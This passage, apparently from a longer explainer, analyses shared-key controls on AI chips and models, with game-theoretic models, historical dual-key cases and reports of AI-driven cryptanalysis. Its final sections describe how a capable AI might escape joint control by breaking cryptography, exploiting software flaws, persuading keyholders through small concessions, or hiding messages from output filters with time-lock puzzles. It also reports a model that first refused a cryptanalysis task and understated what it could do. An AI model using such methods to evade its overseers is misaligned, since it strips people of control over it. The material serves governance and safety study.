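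A factory can compromise devices even when their design is trusted. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose thoroughly examining a random one in every 1,000 devices, which includes photographing the chip's structure in detail. Suppose a factory hides 1,000 compromised devices in its output. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping selection, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The inspectors therefore have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

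| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Random inspection works well when a state has compromised the thousands of chips it would need for secret training, but it is unlikely to find the single compromised chip that could leak a model. Testing one device in 100 would give only a 1% chance of finding that chip. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices to customers at random, so a state that had tampered with a few could not count on receiving them.

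The calculation assumes that the test always detects a compromised device. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a manufacturer could weaken a chip by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without altering the layout that an ordinary optical inspection checks. If the test detected only half of the compromised devices, the 63% would fall to 39%.

### Agreements that lock nothing

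Rivals could avoid the suspicion of kill switches by verifying each other's conduct and leaving the chips unlocked. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI reviewed ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, as they once counted missiles under the START treaties. This is technically possible today, and Ansari's review rates physical inspection as ready to use.

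To check what the chips are doing, each side could log every computation and let the other have a random sample rerun. If 1% of the work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have only about a 5% chance of missing all of it, regardless of the data centre's size. Inspectors could also allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while the text a model writes takes up very little, so the groups could answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code to use this method.

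Verification also requires some trust in hardware. Rerunning a computation takes a machine that both sides trust not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". But the two governments would need to agree on only a few such machines, rather than on a part inside every chip. A hidden flaw in one of these machines could let it leak secrets or approve a forbidden computation, but could not shut down a country's economy.

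Such an agreement is weak because either side can leave it at any moment. All of its chips still work without restriction, so it could begin forbidden training the same day. But the other side could do the same, and would know that it had to. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the first to cheat would then have little more than an even chance of winning, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.675 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), well below the 1 that each side gets from keeping the agreement. The greater danger is that both sides would suddenly have large amounts of computing power free for everything the agreement had forbidden, and the race could be faster and less careful than if they had never stopped.

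Locked chips prevent this sort of sudden exit as long as the lock holds. But if one state secretly found a way around the lock, its rival's chips would still obey the rules. The cheater might then have a 90% chance of winning, which makes cheating worth 1.215 in the model, more than keeping the agreement. If the rules let the cheater stop its rival's chips by refusing to sign the next update, it could increase its advantage further. Opening chips one at a time would be slow, so Aarne and Petrie worry more about a software flaw that a state could exploit on every chip at once. They think such a flaw might make states less willing to accept locks in the first place.

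They suggest a compromise in which the chips refuse only a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and the parties verify the rest by sharing the results of safety tests. Governments could begin with inspections while engineers developed the chip restrictions. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of flexHEG might take less than two years to design and test, after which owners could add it to existing chips.

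If two states each hold one of the two shares needed to run a model, and one of them obtains the whole model, that state can run its copy freely while the other cannot use its share without its partner's consent. The state that kept the agreement would then have to train a replacement. If a neutral party held a third share and any two shares were enough, the cheated state could recover the model with the neutral party's help, but either rival could also try to win that party over.

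## What shared vetoes do to bargaining between rivals

If shared keys work as intended, neither rival can unlock the chips alone or bypass the controls, but each can still stop the other by refusing to sign. A state might use this power to restrain a reckless partner or to blackmail a careful one, and a refusal looks the same in both cases. The danger depends on how many keyholders must agree and on what the chips do if the keyholders can't agree.

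### How many refusals it takes

Refusing to sign has the same effect as destroying a share, so under a k-of-n threshold any n − k + 1 keyholders can block an action.

Rivals may prefer a 3-of-3 lock, which gives each of the three keyholders a veto, but then any of them can also block everything by accident. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 lock needs all three shares, so it shuts everyone out 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A 2-of-3 lock does so only if at least two shares are lost, which happens 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The 3-of-3 lock is safer against theft, however. If a spy has an independent 5% chance of stealing each share, the spy can open a 3-of-3 lock only 0.01% of the time (0.05³) and a 2-of-3 lock 0.7% of the time.

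| Threshold | Refusals needed to block | Losses lock everyone out | An outsider steals enough shares | A keyholder steals enough to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The last column matters most between rivals, because a rival already holds one share. Under 2-of-3 it needs only one more, which it could get from either of the other two keyholders, so this is the weakest of the four rules against a dishonest keyholder.

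These figures assume that each loss or theft is independent, but rivals' risks are connected. If a war had a 5% chance of destroying all three shares at once, a 2-of-3 lock would fail 5% of the time, seven times the rate in the table. If the keyholders all kept their shares in the same kind of security chip, a spy who found one flaw could steal every share. Refusals are even more closely connected because they are decisions, and a government that stops signing gives its rival a reason to stop too.

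The threshold also applies to shares rather than governments, so a 3-of-5 rule can be worse than it looks in the table. If two rivals hold one share each and three neutral countries hold the other three, the neutral countries can act without either rival. If each rival holds two shares and one neutral country holds the fifth, either rival can act with the neutral country's help, as under 2-of-3. Under a k-of-n rule, a state must itself hold at least n − k + 1 shares to be sure of a veto.

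### The cryptographers who lost their key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society, used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 election, so decrypting the result required key shares from all three members of the election committee who held them. According to the association's announcement, which Bellovin reproduced, this was to ensure that no two of them could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. One of the three then irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the result, and the association annulled the election.

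Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the trustee who lost the key had resigned and that the association would switch to a 2-of-3 rule. Under the new rule, the votes can still be decrypted if one share is lost, but two trustees can collude to read them. That trade-off is sensible for a society whose trustees are colleagues, but rivals would find it much harder to accept.

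The society could also easily hold its election again, whereas two states that lost the only key to a jointly trained model might have to retrain it. They might also disagree about whether the loss was an accident, since a keyholder that wanted to end the project could claim to have lost its share. Keeping backups of each share would make a loss less likely but give thieves more copies to steal.

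### When the rules run out

An expiry date makes a refusal to sign much more powerful. In the basic arrangement for AI chips, every approver must sign each new ruleset, and a chip locks when its current ruleset expires. An approver could wait until the last week before expiry and then demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie consider this tactic especially dangerous if the approver has already freed its own chips from the rules.

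Letting some of the approvers extend the old ruleset would weaken this threat, but the approvers would have to decide how many signatures an extension needs. If any one of three approvers can grant an extension, none of them can force concessions from the others by refusing to sign. However, a state could then publicly agree to a stricter ruleset while secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there would be unable to detect that a newer ruleset existed.

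If an extension needs two signatures, this trick requires an accomplice, but two approvers can threaten the third. They might not even have to stop their own chips, because they could sign an extension and keep the file to themselves. Buterin's idea of requiring proof that signatures are public would help with both problems, because nobody could extend the old rules in secret and any extension would be available to every owner.

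Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies for secret extensions. The first is for chips to report which ruleset they are running and block any return to an earlier one. But a state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. The second is to keep each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two rulesets for the same period. They leave the details of that design to further research.

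Voting would avoid some deadlocks. States could have different numbers of votes, and even large companies might negotiate for a few. A supermajority might force a leading developer to share its technology. If a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie calculate the blocking share as total votes minus required votes, or 33, which is one too few.) Major states would still want enough votes for a veto, but they might accept fewer if none could predict who would be in the minority.

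### What a signature is worth

Making expiry less damaging could also reduce blackmail. A chip with an expired ruleset could fall back on a restrictive baseline that still allowed everyday work, instead of locking. Suppose that one state's chips earn it 10 a week and its rival's earn 4. If expiry stops every chip, neither state earns anything without a deal. If they split the gains from a deal evenly, each ends up with 7, so the first state pays its rival 3 a week for a signature.

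Now suppose the fallback rules preserve work worth 8 to the first state and 3 to its rival. Agreement then adds only 3 to their combined earnings. Splitting that gain evenly leaves them with 9.5 and 4.5, and the price of a signature drops from 3 to 0.5.

Aarne and Petrie think that with a good enough fallback, the approvers might not need extensions, and states might tolerate being outvoted. But major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

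The states could also agree that the rules may only become looser. The simplest way to arrange this is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Approvers could not use updates to impose new demands, but they also could not add a restriction after discovering a danger or force owners to repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie imagine such a scheme after a major AI accident, when governments agree that the risk is real but disagree about how large it is. The first ruleset would ban all computation above a moderate size, and later ones would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. Better methods might still eventually make computations below the limit dangerous.

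Another option is to leave the veto as strong as possible. Advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps even threaten human survival, so it may be reasonable to require the consent of all major states before anyone develops it further. The veto would also give weaker states leverage over safety standards and the sharing of benefits.

This argument is stronger than it may seem, because the hope that shared keys would prevent war rests on the same leverage. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the declining state would fight unless its veto reliably brought it more than 0.45 in every period. A fallback generous enough to make blackmail harmless might leave the veto worth less than that. But a veto strong enough to protect the weaker state would also let it extort the stronger one, which has to expect the veto to be used sometimes for protection and sometimes for extortion.

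### How much pressure an agreement can take

A state under pressure may decide to break the agreement instead of giving in. Aarne and Petrie's model from the previous section, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1, can be used to estimate when. If winning is worth W, the chance of catastrophe is c, and the first cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is p, then cheating first is worth W × (1 − c) × p. The expected value for the bloc that was cheated is W × (1 − c) × (1 − p). The agreement is stable as long as cheating first is worth less than 1.

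Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first side to cheat has a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 on average when there is no risk of catastrophe. A 10% risk lowers this to 1.0125, so cheating still pays slightly. Aarne and Petrie say that a risk of about 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, but in this example it has to exceed 11.1%.

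A high enough risk would deter even a bloc that was certain to beat its rival. That requires c to be greater than 1 − 1/W, which is 33% when winning is worth 1.5. (Their paper gives the limit as 1/W, or 67%, apparently by mistake.)

The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised that figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind, and because a race could also cause a great-power war. But a government acts on its own estimate. A government that put the risk at 2% would value cheating at about 1.10 and would not be deterred.

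Even a stable agreement can collapse if one bloc fears that the other is about to cheat. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, cheating first is worth about 0.96, so a bloc that trusts its rival does better to keep the agreement. But if its rival cheats first, it can expect only 0.32. If both cheat at the same time and have an equal chance of winning, each can expect 0.64. On these numbers, a bloc should keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is less than about 12% likely to be about to cheat.

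The model can also be used to estimate how much blackmail an agreement could withstand. With the same 15% risk, if one keyholder uses its veto to extract more than 0.04 from its rival, the rival does better by cheating. If the lock were so hard to escape that the first cheater had only an even chance of winning, this limit would rise to about 0.36. A stronger lock therefore makes cheating less tempting but allows each side to extract more from the other.

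The leading bloc may not join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for an equal partnership. Its rival would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08. Aarne and Petrie expect that such offers could persuade a reluctant leader to join.

The model treats cheating as all or nothing, whereas real governments do many things that merely look suspicious, such as refusing one inspection. A side that discovers a secret data centre has to wonder how many others exist, and the offender may have to accept much more intrusive inspections to regain its trust. The model also implies that if the risk of catastrophe were high enough, a state would not cheat for any lead, however large. In practice, a state with a huge lead could slow down and take more care, which would make cheating attractive again.

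On balance, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on inspections to be more stable than those based on locked chips, unless a few hours of breaking the rules could bring decisive power. They did not find that scenario plausible in 2025.

### Two keys over Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the UN and NATO each held a veto over air strikes. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared six besieged towns and cities "safe areas", but the UN had only lightly armed peacekeepers to protect them from Bosnian Serb forces. NATO had the aircraft. The UN's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, one of the safe areas, describes the arrangement NATO approved in August 1993. Air strikes needed the agreement of both the commander of the UN force and the commander of NATO's forces in southern Europe, and each needed authorisation from their superiors. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use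 of air power himself. Officials called this the "dual key", a name already used for nuclear arrangements such as the one for the Thor missiles.

NATO and the UN were on the same side, but NATO wanted to force the Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials feared reprisals against peacekeepers scattered across Serb-held territory. Several NATO members had soldiers among those peacekeepers and wanted the UN to have a veto for that reason.

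Threats worked when both keyholders seemed ready to act. In February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. The UN Secretary-General asked NATO to authorise air strikes, and NATO gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons or place them under UN control. Most of the weapons moved and the shelling declined, though Russia's decision to send its own peacekeepers to the city may have helped as much as the threat.

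Using the keys was harder. When French peacekeepers came under fire near Bihać that March, approval took so long that no aircraft attacked. In April NATO bombed Serb forces near Goražde, and the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel, then shot down a NATO aircraft during an attack the UN had requested. NATO's commander responded by refusing to approve any more strikes on individual tanks and guns, so both organisations had now used their vetoes.

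In October 1994, NATO nevertheless confirmed that UN and NATO commanders would continue to decide jointly on targets and on carrying out strikes (NATO 1994). In May 1995, the UN commander in Bosnia asked for strikes after a mortar round killed 11 people, but the Secretary-General's representative refused. Later that month the representative did authorise strikes. The Serbs again took hostages, this time holding or trapping more than 400 UN personnel and using some as human shields.

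The Serbs had gained influence over one of the two keys by taking hostages. In July 1995 they attacked Srebrenica. The Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support several times, but their superiors did not act on the requests before the Serbs entered the town, and some may never have arrived. The Serbs then killed thousands of men and boys. The UN later listed its reasons for holding back, including fear of reprisals and worry that officials might not be able to turn the key back once they had turned it.

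The dual key was only partly to blame for this. UN commanders had estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council approved 7,600. Still, the dual key let the most reluctant official decide whether to act. Former officials who met in 2015 agreed that it had hampered an effective response, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015).

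After Srebrenica, the Secretary-General delegated his authority to the UN force's overall commander. On 28 August mortar fire killed 37 people in Sarajevo. The overall commander was away, so the key had passed to the commander in Bosnia. He waited until an exposed UN unit had left Serb-held territory and kept his intentions from the press. That evening he turned the key without consulting his superiors, who learned of it six hours later. NATO began bombing on 30 August.

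By then the two commanders had agreed that the strikes would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had passed. The need for joint agreement, which had made the strikes hard to start, now made them hard to stop, and a UN official told the Serb leader that the UN could not call off the attack. The states that approve AI chips would face a similar choice of default, and each will prefer the one that suits it. A deadlock would stop the chips if they need regular renewal, but would leave them running if the old rules continue automatically.

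### Rebel weapons under lock

Locks have caused less trouble where both sides wanted something to stay unused, which is closer to a pause in AI training than to a jointly run project. But a lock also has to protect the side that gives something up. At Srebrenica, the defenders had surrendered some weapons to the UN. When Serb forces attacked, the defenders asked for the weapons back, and the UN refused because it considered the town's defence its own responsibility. Near Sarajevo, Serb forces twice took heavy weapons from collection points that UN soldiers were supposed to monitor.

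El Salvador's peace agreement of January 1992 gave the disarming side a key to its own stored weapons. The FMLN, a rebel movement, gathered its fighters and weapons at 15 sites. Stored weapons were kept behind two locks, one belonging to the FMLN and the other to the UN observer mission. The government had no key, and the UN could not hand it the weapons without the FMLN's key. The rebels could have broken the UN's lock to take the weapons back, but doing so would have exposed them at once.

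The rebels' real leverage came from the timetable. The deal, reproduced in Derechos Human Rights' *Peace Agreements*, required at least 20% of the fighters to return to civilian life within 90 days of the ceasefire, and at least 80% by late September. Over the same months, the government had to begin transferring land to former fighters and open the academy for a new civilian police force. Each side could slow down if the other did. By 19 October, only 40% of the fighters had returned to civilian life, and the government was behind on the land transfers and the new police force. According to *Ceremony in El Salvador marks formal end to 12-year conflict*, the UN Secretary-General proposed moving the final date from the end of October to 15 December.

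The ceasefire held throughout the delay. Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, part of a database of peace agreements, records only one close call in 1992. In late October the government sent police, many of them recently demobilised soldiers, into a land dispute, and the UN mission and the archbishop of San Salvador intervened before it escalated. The rebels kept using their last weapons as leverage. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* reports that they would destroy these weapons only if the government kept its promises, and that they reached a deal on 4 February 1993 and destroyed them a week later.

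However, many weapons had never been behind the locks. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons* reports that the UN mission admitted the FMLN had surrendered only about 70% of its weapons by the December deadline. The rest included thousands of rifles, mortars and grenades hidden in three countries. The discovery of some of these in Nicaragua in 1993 raised tensions but did not restart the war, according to the Peace Accords Matrix.

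The peace survived such a large breach that something other than the locks must have been holding it together. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Guns and Violence in the El Salvador Peace Negotiations* (2008) emphasises that a rebel offensive in November 1989 showed that neither side could win. The US Congress then halved military aid to the government and made the rest depend partly on progress in the peace talks. The UN mediated, and the agreement offered the rebels a legal political party, land and places in the new police force. They still hid weapons, apparently as insurance in case the government broke its word.

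Under Nepal's peace agreement of November 2006, the Maoist rebels stored their weapons in containers in their camps, under a single lock, and kept the keys themselves. UN monitors had no key, but they installed alarms and inspected the containers. The army locked away an equal number of weapons on the same terms. In September 2007 the Maoists left the interim government because they wanted Nepal to become a republic immediately. They could have opened the containers at any time, but they chose to negotiate and rejoined the government in December, after the other parties agreed to abolish the monarchy. The Maoists had seats in the interim parliament and an election to prepare for. Taking back their weapons would have set off the alarms and warned an army that still had most of its own.

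## Whether keyholders keep control of a more capable system

Unlike the weapons in Nepal's containers, an AI system under shared keys might be able to work toward its own release. It might be better than its keyholders at mathematics, at finding flaws in software and at arguing a case. Secret sharing itself would hold against a system of any ability. But the signatures and encryption around it depend on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a system better at mathematics might find a way to solve them. It might also exploit bugs in the software that runs them, or persuade the keyholders to change their minds.

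### What no intelligence can work out

In the earlier example of Shamir's method, the share 59 alone would not help even a superintelligence work out which of the 97 possible secrets is the right one.

This guarantee depends on the dealer choosing the slope of the line at random. If a faulty random number generator could have produced only 17 or 18, the holder of 59 would know that the secret was 42 or 41. A capable system would look for a fault like that, or for a forgotten copy of the secret.

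Joint control also needs digital signatures and, in some versions, homomorphic encryption. Wang and colleagues make the optimistic case that cryptography of this kind remains secure however intelligent the attacker is, provided that the hardness assumptions are true and no key leaks. The assumptions they list concern factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves (a type of equation behind many modern signatures).

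Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Cryptographers believe them because skilled people have looked for shortcuts for decades and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search has been, and in 2026 AI systems began searching too.

### A year of AI cryptanalysis

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices, the grids of points on which HAWK depends, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

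The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Recovering larger keys remained infeasible, and doubling the key size would have restored security. But efficiency was HAWK's main attraction, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to The Hacker News (2026). *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

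Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack has no practical use, because the weakened version scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of 10, and the victim would still need to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The model's initial refusal to try is more worrying for keyholders. It wrote that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and tried only after a few messages of encouragement. Keyholders who tested whether a system could break their cryptographic controls, and accepted its first answer, might badly underestimate it.

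In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why he worried more about public-key schemes like HAWK than about ciphers like AES. A cipher only has to scramble data thoroughly, so its designers can make it as messy as they like. Public-key cryptography needs a problem with enough structure for the owner of a secret to reverse a calculation that nobody else can. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thought that too few researchers had studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. The attack on HAWK applied known mathematical tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

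Green still thought the timing was nearly ideal. Governments and companies are replacing their public-key cryptography, so AI can expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them, and those that survive will deserve more trust. This is a good argument for rivals to wait to choose a signature scheme until AI systems have attacked the candidates for a few years. But it assumes that some candidates will survive and that whoever finds an attack will publish it.

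AI can also strengthen cryptography. On 23 July, two teams posted proofs that solved the same open problem in unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that an eavesdropper cannot split it into two copies that are both readable once the key is revealed. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that both teams credited the same AI model with the central idea. Rivals would benefit greatly from encrypted weights that nobody could copy, but the new result protects only a single bit and can be used only once.

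On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-found method for attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new American standards based on lattices, with a quantum computer. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic" because it would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The panel found no new way for ordinary computers to break such schemes, but it expected researchers to make the quantum attack more efficient. Practical homomorphic encryption uses similar structured lattices, so anyone who planned to keep a dangerous AI in an encrypted box for decades would have to follow research on such attacks closely.

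In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect America's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are keeping their methods secret. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

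Neither company has named the weak algorithms. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security firm Bitsight read the same instructions as a checklist that implied no such weakness. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one such curve, which is consistent with the cryptographer's reading but doesn't prove it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised replacing anything that used elliptic curves or RSA.

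Threshold signatures that rely on elliptic curves could be forged if those curves are weak. Most configurations in the FROST specification use curves of about 256 bits. Someone who knew how to exploit a weakness in them could forge a joint licence without obtaining a single share. The forged licence would pass a chip's check, so the keyholders would get no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they found to the US government, but a state that made the same discovery while its own chips were under a joint lock would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

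### Replacing a lock that is already in use

According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA's advisory defines readiness as the ability to change algorithms rather than faith in any one of them. Changing algorithms is hard for a lock inside a chip. Petrie's small circuits can check only the type of signature they were built for. Firmware is easier to change, but a chip accepts new firmware only with the approvers' signatures, and someone who can forge those signatures can also forge an update. The new signature scheme therefore has to be in place before the old one fails.

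The simplest protection is to require two signatures for every permission, from schemes based on different mathematics. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing during the life of a chip, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The true figure would be higher, because an AI system that can break one scheme is more likely to be able to break the other. Martin reports that the panel gave similar advice about combining schemes.

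One of the two could be a hash-based signature, which does not rely on a structured problem. To prepare a signed yes or no, a keyholder picks two large random numbers and publishes a hash of each. Later the keyholder reveals the first number for yes or the second for no, and the chip checks it against the published hash. Longer messages take more numbers, and each pair works only once, but a forger would have to reverse the hash, which has as little structure to exploit as a cipher. NIST has standardised a more elaborate scheme of this type. The chip could check a separate signature from each keyholder, so the keyholders would not need a threshold version.

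Green briefly raised the possibility that AI would undermine every known problem suitable for public-key encryption. Secret sharing, good ciphers and hash-based signatures would still work. Rivals could still license chips jointly, and three parties could still run a program under secure multiparty computation, provided no two of them colluded. Homomorphic encryption would no longer be secure, and the single-machine version of Christiano's box depends on it.

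Replacing the cryptography would also not protect copies that a spy had already made. If keyholders once sent a decryption key over a link protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography, anyone who recorded the traffic and copied the encrypted weights could keep both until the weakness became public, then use it to recover the key and decrypt the weights.

### Proved protocols and the software that runs them

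Before it attacked any algorithm, Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. According to Anthropic, the mathematics was sound, but programmers had implemented it incorrectly. A keyholder's signing software would probably use such a library.

The model found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software that Anthropic tried it on. Language models now find so many bugs that the people who check and repair software are struggling to keep up. Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, but that is less reassuring for a keyholder than for the average computer user, because a system trying to get past a particular lock needs only one flaw in the right device.

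The lock's own code could be much better than average. A program that collects shares and signs a file is tiny compared with a browser, and engineers can prove that it meets its specification, increasingly with help from AI. But Green cautions that a computer-checked proof depends heavily on how people word the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. A theorem stating that a device signs only when two officials press a button could be true of a device that shows the officials one request and signs another.

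In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each transfer. Tampered software showed the signers a routine payment and they approved it, so the thieves did not need to break the signature scheme or steal a key.

Institutions can take much longer to replace weak cryptography than an attacker takes to break it. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the December weaknesses before almost anyone else, but they expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography only in the first half of 2027. Japan's target for its government agencies is 2035. Rival keyholders would have to agree on a replacement before installing it on every chip.

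Defenders can use the same models to search their own software first, which is one reason the two companies give for testing what their models can do. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. Searching with the models works well while defenders have the best one. If rivals jointly hold the most capable system, the best tool for checking the shared-key controls would be the system under those controls, and the rivals would have to decide how far to trust its report.

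### Persuading the people with the keys

A system that cannot break the cryptography may be able to persuade keyholders to use their keys. One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* thought that it might not need to communicate with them. It could create extraordinary people in its own mind, and its guards might become less willing to keep it confined out of concern for those people. Christiano replied that if an AI can use people's values to influence them without communicating, putting it in a box does not add to the danger. Keyholders who read a system's answers would be easier to influence, because it could tailor its arguments to them.

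Officials guarding a dangerous system should be harder to persuade than most people. They have a strong reason to be careful, because approving the wrong request might cause a disaster. They can take their time, consult colleagues, and have someone else read the system's messages first. They would also know that the system might be trying to get something from them.

In other respects officials would be easier targets. The system could deal with the same few people for years and learn what convinces each of them. It could ask for small concessions rather than its freedom. For example, it could give excellent reasons to relax one rule for one medical project, then return a month later with another request. It would need to convince only enough keyholders to meet the threshold.

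A higher threshold helps a great deal if keyholders decide independently. Suppose that each of nine keyholders has a 10% chance of approving a harmful request, and that six must agree. The chance that at least six approve is then about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose that they all consult the same AI adviser, and that one time in 20 its advice is wrong and raises each keyholder's chance of approving to 90%. The harmful request would then succeed about 5% of the time, roughly 800 times as often.

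The two proofs in July show how easily shared advice can produce agreement. The teams did not know of each other, but both had heard the problem raised at the same talk and consulted the same model, and they reached the same result within hours. That result was correct, but keyholders who all consulted one model might agree just as readily when it was wrong.

Rivals could insist on separate AI advisers, and using different models should help. GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview, for example, took different mathematical approaches to attacking HAWK. But developers train some models on other models' answers, so an American and a Chinese adviser might share more blind spots than their governments would expect. If keyholders wrote down each decision without using AI before they read the advice, they would at least have a record of how often the advice changed their decisions.

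### Influence through approved answers

Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI system must give people answers to be useful, and those answers can affect what the keyholders approve next. If they ask it to draft a treaty, plan an electricity grid or design the next generation of chips, the system could gain influence over their affairs even if they properly authorize every use.

An early comment on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggested that it would be safer to have the system write a textbook on building a friendly AI than to have it produce a finished one. Several generations of researchers would each write a new textbook for the next, in the hope that any fragile manipulation in the original would be lost along the way. Christiano objected that a book able to control its reader's mind could make the reader write an equally harmful successor. Another commenter doubted that text could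 reliably do this to anyone. A reply argued that mind control would be unnecessary, because a single gap in the textbook's argument, hidden by extremely persuasive hand-waving, might be enough to make people build the wrong thing.

A filter, the obvious safeguard, is a program that reads each of the system's answers and blocks harmful ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that filters have a fundamental limit. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only by doing a set amount of work one step after another.

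One such puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16. When the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody else knows how to find the factors, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

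A language model chooses its words partly at random. Ball and colleagues describe a model that instead makes those choices using a message locked in a puzzle and disguised as random numbers, so its answer still reads normally. Someone with enough computing time can recover the choices from the answer, solve the puzzle and read the message, but a filter without that time cannot tell the answer from an ordinary one.

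They proved that for any ordinary model, there could be a harmful one whose answers no efficient filter could distinguish from the ordinary model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model, as long as the outside world, where the harm happens, has much more. They proved a similar limit for filters that screen the questions, but only for filters much faster than the model.

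The theorem depends on another hardness assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist. A fast way to factor large numbers would break the version in the example, along with RSA signatures, though cryptographers have also built versions from lattices. The theorem also requires that the answers leave enough room for random choice. Most importantly, the proof constructs a harmful model on purpose and does not imply that ordinary training would produce one. It rules out a guarantee that a filter will work on every system, and keyholders would want that guarantee if they suspected their own system of being hostile.

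Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 prompts designed to get harmful answers, using three models altered to answer them. With one filter, 20% to 23% of the prompts passed the check and produced answers that also passed. With the other, 66% to 71% did. Both filters were small and far from the best that a joint project could build, so these results show the weakness of small filters more than they support the theorem.

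Their remedy is to give overseers access to the model's internal workings and to use as much computing power for safety as for the model itself. Such access is hard to reconcile with encrypting the model, which hides those workings from every keyholder.

Christiano's idea of asking only questions with a single checkable answer avoids much of the problem. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is easy when harmful answers are easy to recognize, and an answer with only one acceptable form has no random choices in which to hide a message. Keyholders could ask whether a particular theorem is true, have a computer check the proof inside the box, and release only the verdict. They could also ask for an input that makes a certain program crash, and accept only the shortest one, or the alphabetically first if several tie.

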